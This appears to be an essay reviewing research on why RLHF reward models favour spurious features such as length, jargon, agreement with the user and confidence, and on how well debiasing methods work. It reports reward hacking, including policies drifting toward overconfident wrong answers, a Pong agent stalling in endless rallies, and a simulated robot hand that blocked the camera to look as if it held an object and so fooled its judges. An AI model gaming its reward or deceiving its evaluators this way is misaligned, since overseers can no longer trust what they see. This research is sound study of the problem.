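Rewriting a response can separate the two possibilities. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to exaggerate one feature of a response at a time: its length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. The model then rewrote the exaggerated version without the feature, so that it had written both versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

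The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of the pairs testing list structure. People liked lists too, so human taste could explain most of the models' preference for them. It can't explain the results for jargon and vagueness, where the models disagreed with people more than half the time. Across all five features, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to prefer it (0.36).

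Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train these reward models. When only one response had a list structure, it won 65.5% of the time, a contingency of 0.31. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, a contingency of 0.09. Jargon may have had its small advantage because responses with technical terms often show more expertise. When the rewriting added jargon without any expertise, the reward models still favoured it much more often than people did.

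These tests record which response scores higher, not by how much. If two responses differ only in jargon, even a tiny weight on jargon decides the comparison. The results therefore show the direction of a reward model's bias, but they may make it look larger than it is.

The direction of the length bias seems to depend on the training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared an incorrect solution of about 180 words with a correct one, either similar in length or padded to nearly 480 words. The oldest model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses,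 and seem to have created the opposite preference. The oldest model also had a different design, so the data may not fully explain the contrast. But a built-in preference for long responses does not easily explain why some models penalized length.

### The model may measure quality badly

A reward model estimates quality from the text of a response and will sometimes misjudge whether a proof is valid or a program works, but it can measure length almost perfectly. This difference in accuracy can make the model keep giving weight to length, even if people choose responses on quality alone.

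Suppose the true difference in quality between two responses has a variance of 1 across comparisons. The difference in a spurious feature also has a variance of 1, and its correlation with the quality difference, ρ, is 0.8. The model has access only to measured quality, which equals true quality plus random noise with variance v. The least-squares prediction of true quality then has these weights:

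weight on measured quality = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + v − ρ²)

weight on the spurious feature = ρv / (1 + v − ρ²)

| Variance of the noise | Weight on measured quality | Weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

Without noise, the spurious feature gets no weight, as in the previous section. With a noise variance of 0.5, it gets more weight than measured quality. A reward model predicts choices rather than quality, but the ratio between its two weights is the same if the differences are jointly normal and centred on zero.

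The spurious weight improves the model's predictions, so collecting more comparisons will not remove it. With a noise variance of 0.5, measured quality alone accounts for 67% of the variance in true quality, and adding the spurious feature raises this to 79%. The spurious feature has no contingency once we hold true quality fixed, but the model can control only for measured quality. Among responses with the same measured quality, those with more of the spurious feature are better on average.

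This stops being true once a policy can change the spurious feature without changing true quality. In the example, raising the spurious feature by one unit adds 0.47 to the predicted quality, more than the 0.42 added by raising true quality by one unit.

Random mistakes by raters make their choices less consistent but do not make the spurious feature informative for a model that can measure quality exactly.

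*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates a similar case. A hidden variable, the user's engagement, raised both the quality of a response's content and its length. Preference depended on content alone, but the simulated reward model had a noisy measure of content and an exact measure of length. Regression gave length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero. Fokoué attributes this weight to the hidden common cause. That explains why length and content are correlated, but despite this correlation, length would have received no weight if the model had measured content exactly.

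In another of Fokoué's simulations, a classifier predicted a label from a shape and a colour. The shape identified the label correctly about 85% of the time. The classifier relied more on the colour as it became a more reliable guide in the training data. When the colour matched the label in 98% of training examples, the classifier's accuracy approached 99% on the training data but fell to 14% on new examples in which the colour was usually wrong.

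If noisy measurement matters in real reward models, a less capable model should rely more on spurious features than a more capable one trained in the same way. Results from Fein and colleagues allow a rough test. For each reward model, the researchers took questions on which it preferred the correct response, added a suggested answer to the user's question, and checked whether the model still preferred the correct response. Agreement with the user is a plausible spurious feature because users are often right.

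Two of these reward models shared a training procedure and a family of language models, but one had 8 billion parameters and the other 0.6 billion. When the suggestion was wrong, the larger model gave the response that agreed with it the higher score 24% of the time, compared with 43% for the smaller model. We would expect this difference if the smaller model had a noisier measure of correctness. But when the suggestion was right, the smaller model still gave the correct response the lower score 16% of the time, compared with 4% for the larger model. Its scores therefore seem less stable in general, and some of the 43% may not be due to agreement with the user.

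### Easy features come first

A reward model that can measure quality well may still learn to do so slowly because of gradient starvation, in which an easier feature removes most of the error early in training and leaves little gradient for learning quality.

Suppose the winner is the better response in every comparison and also has an easily detected spurious feature in 95% of them. In the other 5%, only the loser has that feature. Before training, the average error is 0.5. Suppose the model then learns to use the spurious feature, and only that feature, so that it gives the response with the feature a 95% chance of winning. Its error is 0.05 on the usual comparisons and 0.95 on the exceptions, so the average is

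0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

The quality weight now grows less than a fifth as fast as it did at the start. The exceptions, which make up 5% of the data, account for half of that growth. If the spurious feature accompanied 99% of winners, the average error would fall to about 0.02, and the quality weight would grow a twenty-fifth as fast as it did at the start.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026), a network learned to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures whose backgrounds usually matched the bird. The researchers tracked its output for the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. In pictures of landbirds on land, the largest group, the output for the background levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird.

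They also derived a condition under which the background dominates early training:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here α is the share of pictures in which the background matches the bird, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the background and the bird as features. The factor 2α − 1 has the same form as the contingency of a feature in pairwise comparisons. When the background matches in 95% of pictures, it dominates at first if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. At 75%, it must be more than twice as strong.

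When the condition holds, the network's early loss is below 0.69 for pictures with a matching background and above 0.69 for the others. A model with no preference has a loss of 0.69, so the network at first tends to get the unusual pictures wrong. This result covers only the start of training, and Fazla and Hashemi don't define the strength of a feature, so we can't use the condition to predict which features will dominate in a new dataset. Whether an early advantage lasts depends on how many exceptions follow and when the developers stop training.

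Which features a reward model learns first may also depend on the language model it is built from. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, argue that a reward model can inherit signals from its language model that are unrelated to preference, and then amplify them.

Fein and colleagues' results give some support to this view. Two of the reward models they tested had the same number of parameters and the same training procedure but were built from different language models. One preferred agreement with a wrong suggestion 24% of the time and the other 31%. The choice of language model therefore seems to matter, but this comparison can't show whether that is because the models differ in how easily they represent agreement or in how well they recognise correct answers.

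### The comparisons may not separate the features

A model can correct an early mistake only if its data contain comparisons that expose the mistake. This depends partly on how the developers produced the responses. Movva and colleagues compare two datasets whose creators gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In one, the responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For the other, the creators asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed mostly in content. If every pair in a dataset has the same tone, people's choices can't show whether tone matters, and the reward model's treatment of tone will depend on what it learned elsewhere.

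When two features nearly always vary together, the data contain only a little evidence about the separate effect of each. Suppose quality and a spurious feature have a correlation of 0.99. Quality then accounts for 98% of the variance in the spurious feature, leaving 2% from which a model can learn that the feature doesn't matter. An ordinary regression would need about 50 times as many comparisons to estimate the spurious feature's weight as precisely as it would if the two were uncorrelated.

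Moya and colleagues used a correlation of 0.99 in a hotel-choice task. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, read descriptions of two hotels and chose one. Quality depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. The spurious features included the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. The researchers trained the model by direct preference optimization, then tested it on new pairs of hotels.

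| Relation between spurious features and quality in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% |
| Removed | 74% |
| Reversed | 64% |

The model had clearly come to rely on the spurious features, since its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when they stopped being informative. But it had also learned something about quality, because it still chose the better hotel more often than not when the spurious features favoured the worse one. Before training, the model may already have encoded people's preference for cheap, well-rated hotels close to where they need to be, which could have partly blocked learning about lobbies and employees. We can't tell from the three accuracies whether this happened, because none of them was measured before training.

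A neural network without such knowledge did much worse. Moya and colleagues generated quality and spurious features, then used a random nonlinear function to mix them so that the network did not receive them separately. After training, its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the spurious features favoured the better response than when they favoured the worse one. When the researchers reversed the correlation, the network chose the better response only about 25% of the time. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as they increased the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

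That increase should have helped if the only problem had been a shortage of exceptions, because a dataset 64 times as large contains about 64 times as many of them. Moya and colleagues see the plateau as support for their claim that spurious weight persists even with unlimited data. A feature's correlation with quality is not enough to make spurious weight persist if people choose on quality and the model can measure it exactly (see the previous section). But the network had to recover quality from the scrambled inputs. If its estimate was noisy, more data would not have removed the spurious weight.

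When a spurious feature is highly correlated with quality, even a little noise in the measure of quality is enough to give that feature substantial weight. With a correlation of 0.99 and a noise variance of only 0.02, the formulas for noisy quality give both features a weight of about 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, the same noise would give the spurious feature a weight of only 0.04. A dataset that rarely separates the two features therefore makes a model much more sensitive to small errors in how it measures quality. The easier feature can also dominate for longer during training, because few comparisons contradict it.

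Less extreme coincidences may do less damage. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues planted spurious patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. For example, correct answers contained an irrelevant date and incorrect ones did not. They trained language models of three sizes with three methods. Direct preference optimization and a related method called KTO learn from both good and bad responses, while supervised fine-tuning imitates only good ones.

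Accuracy often fell when the pattern was more common, but not always. On mathematics problems, the two preference-based methods did better than imitation at both levels, and their accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly as the pattern became more common. On questions about a document, imitation usually did better, with about 40% to 48% accuracy in some tasks, compared with 30% to 34% for the other two methods. Shuieh and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that seeing wrong solutions next to right ones helps a model distinguish steps of reasoning, while imitating a whole answer helps it use the document. Some of the differences were already present at the 10% level, so they may reflect how well each method suits the task more than how well it resists spurious patterns.

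Even at the 90% level, a tenth of the data lacked the planted pattern. A model could learn from these examples what made an answer correct, much as a rat can learn that a light is redundant if the noise and shock occur without it on some trials.

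## Does removing a known bias from the reward solve the problem?

Developers who find that a reward model favours long responses can keep their comparison data and change the model. They can add a separate part that learns the effect of length, correct the finished model's scores, or compute the score from a representation that leaves length out. Each approach can weaken the bias it targets but doesn't guarantee a better policy, because the reward still contains other spurious features and the policy will produce responses unlike those that people compared.

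### Giving length its own part of the model

In 2023 and 2024, several groups gave length a separate part of the reward model. Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a main model alongside a second one meant to pick up length. They combined the two as a product of experts, which multiplies the odds that each model gives to a choice. In a Bradley-Terry model, this amounts to adding the margins:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(m_main + m_length)

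Yang and colleagues describe ODIN, a 2024 design that splits the final layer into one part that scores quality and another that scores length. In both designs, developers discard the length part before training a policy.

This resembles deliberate blocking. Because the two parts share one error, the main part learns little from comparisons that length explains and much more from those it doesn't explain. The noise in Kamin's experiment similarly limited learning about the light, but here the developers discard the first cue afterwards.

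The method can go too far when length is partly informative. Suppose people choose on quality alone, the differences in quality and length each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If we train the length part first and use least squares, it gets a weight of 0.8, because it has no other way to predict quality. The main part then has to explain what is left:

quality − 0.8 × length

A main part that can measure both features will learn this. Once the developers discard the length part, the remaining score penalises length, even though people never did.

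ODIN trains its quality score to be uncorrelated with length, but this requirement can cause the same mistake. In the example, a perfect measure of quality would have a 0.8 correlation with length. To bring the correlation to 0, the model would have to subtract 0.8 × length from that measure.

Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence of this drawback from Bu and colleagues (2025). Using two-headed models and balancing the training data for length each reduced the correlation between reward and length. But the resulting models predicted people's preferences less accurately overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

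### Correcting a finished model

Other methods leave training unchanged and adjust the scores afterward. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty for each character. Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use regression to estimate the average score at each length, then subtract that average. If better responses tend to be longer, this also removes some of the reward for quality.

Fein and colleagues correct the model's internal state rather than its score. They average the states that a reward model produces for long and short responses to the same prompts, and the difference between the averages gives a direction for length. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is the state for a new response, the corrected state is

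h′ = h − (h·u)u

The model then computes its score from h′. This works best if the model represents length along a single direction that carries no information about quality.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) try to remove bias by intervening on individual neurons. They measured five features of 500 examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the user's wording. For each feature, they found the neurons whose activity correlated with it most strongly, either positively or negatively. When the reward model scores a new response, they hold these neurons at their median values so that differences in style can't affect the score through those neurons. The method assumes that these neurons carry little information about quality, which a correlation with style can't establish.

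Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with the two length corrections. The table gives results for one reward model, FsfairX. The better response has the more elaborate style on the "easy" questions, and the worse response has it on the "hard" ones. The last three columns describe a policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after direct preference optimization on comparisons that the reward model labelled. A language model judged this policy's responses against GPT-4 Turbo's.

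| Correction | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Policy's average length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 50% | 2,368 | 50% | 38% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82% | 60% | 1,881 | 47% | 44% |
| Regression on length | 60% | 80% | 1,929 | 47% | 43% |
| Neurons held at median | 89% | 49% | 2,345 | 51% | 39% |

Regression reversed the bias. The corrected model was right more often when the better response had the plainer style, so it seems to have penalised style or length too much.

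Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids such trade-offs, but it hardly changed the bias in FsfairX. Accuracy on the hard questions fell slightly, and the policy's responses were almost as long as before. The method had altered only about 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million neurons. In a smaller reward model it altered about 21,000 of 1.2 million, and accuracy on the hard questions rose from 46% to 48%. The policies improved in most comparisons, but these results don't show that a weaker style bias caused the improvement.

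### Separating quality from style

A more ambitious approach computes the reward from only one part of the model's representation. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that the representation can be split this way under certain conditions. They train a network to compress each response into a set of numbers from which it can reconstruct the text. Training also makes one group of these numbers statistically independent of a measured stand-in for the bias, such as length. A reward model then learns from that group alone.

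The guarantee requires the measured stand-in to affect every spurious part of the representation. The theorem also defines the "bias-free" part as the largest part independent of the stand-in. If quality and length are correlated in the data, quality doesn't meet this definition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be preserved. This is a serious restriction because spurious features are often correlated with quality.

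A second theorem needs no measured stand-in, but it requires several labellers with different biases. Every labeller must respond to all the bias-free features, and no spurious feature may influence every labeller. If every labeller likes a confident tone, the method can't distinguish confidence from quality.

Ng and colleagues tested the version with a measured stand-in. In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers during training, and they then varied how often it did so. The lowest accuracy across these conditions was 63% for their method and 47% for an ordinary reward model. In another test, shoe reviews that mentioned colour were positive in training and those that mentioned size were negative. When they changed this relation, the lowest accuracy was 60% for their method and 31% for the ordinary model.

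Much of the second improvement may have come from the compressed representation rather than the separation. A reward model that used both groups of numbers still reached 55%, and one that used only the supposedly spurious group reached 53%. The separation did reduce a direct measure of bias, from 0.42 with both groups to 0.15. The researchers didn't train a policy on any of these rewards.

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, doesn't require developers to name the spurious features. It splits the representation into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. Another head tries to predict people's choices from the second part, and training changes the representation to make that prediction fail. But if length predicts choices, this training pushes length out of the second part and potentially into the first, where it can affect the reward. Limiting the information in the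 first part won't necessarily remove length, because length helps the model predict choices. Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM was less sensitive to length and to agreement with the user, but its training objective doesn't guarantee this.

### When the policy changes in another way

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens to a policy after developers correct one bias. They define reward bias substitution as occurring when the correction changes some other spurious feature of the policy's responses and true quality does not improve. The substitution is harmful if quality falls. They distinguish substitution from overcorrection, in which quality falls but the other spurious features stay the same.

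To demonstrate substitution, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a fixed reward model, with the policy producing four responses to each prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and ran the training four times with each penalty. Afterwards they asked the policy general-knowledge questions and had it state how likely its answer was to be correct.

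| Measurement | Before this training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

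The largest penalty shortened the responses as intended without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But the policy gave more wrong answers to open questions and expressed slightly more confidence in them. Its confidence also became less reliable as a sign of which answers were correct. None of this happened without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it. There was no reliable change in how often the policy abandoned an answer when the user questioned it.

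They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly. However, they didn't test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident of this policy's responses. Confidence rose by only four percentage points, so the explanation is less clear than the drop in accuracy.

The size of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens. A penalty of 4 roughly restored the original length, and its effect on accuracy could have been due to chance. A penalty of 8 clearly harmed accuracy, but it also made responses 22 tokens shorter than they were before training. The experiment therefore shows that a strong length penalty can harm accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that merely cancelling a length bias would do so.

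Miao and colleagues (2025) also tested a fixed length penalty, with other language models and another reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that it refused too many requests. Refusals weren't measured without the penalty, so the comparison can't show that the penalty caused them.

### Why stored responses cannot settle the matter

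Developers usually check a correction on a stored set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developers know the true quality of every stored response.

Their proof uses three features, here called length, confidence and quality. The reward model gives each a weight of 1, although only quality matters. The features are independent in the stored responses, so subtracting length from the score seems to correct the length bias perfectly.

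But the policy starts from a reference model in which the features may be correlated. Suppose they follow a joint normal distribution, each with a variance of 1. Training on a linear reward then shifts the policy's average for each feature, and removing length from the reward changes that average by

−(covariance of the feature with length in the reference model) / β

where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. The table shows four reference models with β equal to 1. In all of them, confidence and quality are uncorrelated with each other.

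| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the reference model. The reward model, the correction and the stored responses are the same in every row, so any score based on them alone must be the same too.

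Confidence rises in this example because shorter responses from the reference model tend to be more confident. The reward's weight on confidence never changes, so the process differs from the recovery of an overshadowed cue, in which an animal responds more to one cue after another has lost its strength.

In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, so removing length from the reward lowers confidence. Lamparth and colleagues still call the third case substitution, because their definition covers any change in another spurious feature. We therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the policy has begun to exploit that feature more or less.

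Scores on stored data can still be informative despite this result. In a study that Lamparth and colleagues discuss, Wen and colleagues trained policies against ten reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on stored comparisons and the outcome for the policy was 0.61 with one form of reinforcement learning, and 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses. However, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

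The theorem also has an exception when the stored responses come from the reference model and developers know β. They can then estimate what the trained policy will do by giving more weight to high-scoring responses. The estimate becomes poor when training moves the policy far from the reference model. For example, if the scores divided by β are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, 10,000 stored responses give an estimate about as reliable as one response from the trained policy.

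### Checking the policy's own outputs

Lamparth and colleagues recommend training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing their responses. Developers should measure the change in true quality and in every other spurious feature they can list, including at least confidence and agreement with the user. They should also repeat the test with a second reference model. A version that takes less compute has each reward model choose the best of many responses.

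These measurements are enough to identify the outcome, but this follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes. In practice, measuring true quality still requires a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases. The test can rule out substitution only for the listed features.

They used the cheaper version to retest two published corrections for length bias. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 responses to a prompt, with and without the correction. The table gives the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt. The length-adjusted win rate compares the corrected model's choices with the uncorrected model's, so 50% means no change.

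| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, direction removed | Correlation, regression | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
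| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Regression reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to all prompts were pooled. But a reward model that selects a response only compares responses to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter ones. On school mathematics problems, the same correction left all five favouring longer responses, and the accuracy of the RewardBench 2 model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

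Removing the length direction worked better for most models, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 model's win rate to 46.2% while almost eliminating the correlation with length. Regression gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest preference for short responses but slightly improved its win rate. A weaker correlation with the targeted feature is therefore a poor substitute for measuring quality. The win rates also warrant some caution because the adjustment for length is imperfect. The researchers measured no other spurious features in this test, so they can't tell whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

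They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the retest above. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen gave too little evidence to classify. None measured the confidence of the trained policy's responses.

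Lamparth and colleagues conclude that none of the 30 methods can certify a successful correction. Some of the methods may well have succeeded, but the evidence to show it is missing. Lamparth and colleagues also set a strict standard, which requires every other spurious feature to stay the same. A developer might reasonably accept a slightly more confident policy if its answers were much better.

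### What happens after training ends?

An animal keeps receiving outcomes after it has learned about a cue. When Annau stopped the shocks, most of his rats eventually resumed pressing during the noise, because each noise without a shock weakened their expectation of one. A finished reward model gets no such feedback. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed, so it could not learn to score confident wrong answers lower, however many the policy gave.

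Developers can restore some of this feedback by asking people to compare the current policy's responses and then retraining the reward model. In the earlier example with a noisy measure of quality, a spurious feature received a weight of 0.47 because it correlated with quality. Suppose the policy learns to add the feature to good and bad responses alike, so the correlation falls to 0. Retraining on comparisons of these responses gives the feature a weight of 0 and raises the weight on measured quality from 0.42 to 0.67.

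Christiano and colleagues (2017) found evidence for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots, using comparisons of short clips of behaviour. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. Little in the early clips had trained the reward model to give this behaviour a low score. But these were small tasks with their own scoring rules, so we can't infer from them how often developers of language models would need new comparisons.

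The new labels have to come from outside the reward model. Shinoda and colleagues trained their policies on responses from the same language models, but a reward model chose the better response in each comparison. A policy can learn the reward model's preferences from such comparisons, but they can't show that the reward model is wrong.

Even comparisons by people differ from the outcomes an animal receives. A rat can learn that no shock followed a cue, but a comparison has a winner even when both responses are bad, unless people can declare a tie. If the policy now sounds equally confident in every response, confidence adds the same amount to both scores in a comparison, so the comparisons can't reduce the weight the reward model gives it. Developers would need to include less confident responses, perhaps from an earlier version of the policy.

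Fresh comparisons also correct only the errors that people can see. In a simulated grasping task from OpenAI's account of the 2017 work, a robot placed its hand between the camera and the object. It appeared to be holding the object, and the people judging the clips approved. They would have approved more clips from the same camera too.

Labellers who can't check the answer to a general-knowledge question are in a similar position. If they tend to choose the more confident of two equally good answers, a reward model trained on their choices will give weight to confidence. If the developers remove that weight and then retrain on new comparisons from the same labellers, the weight will come back.
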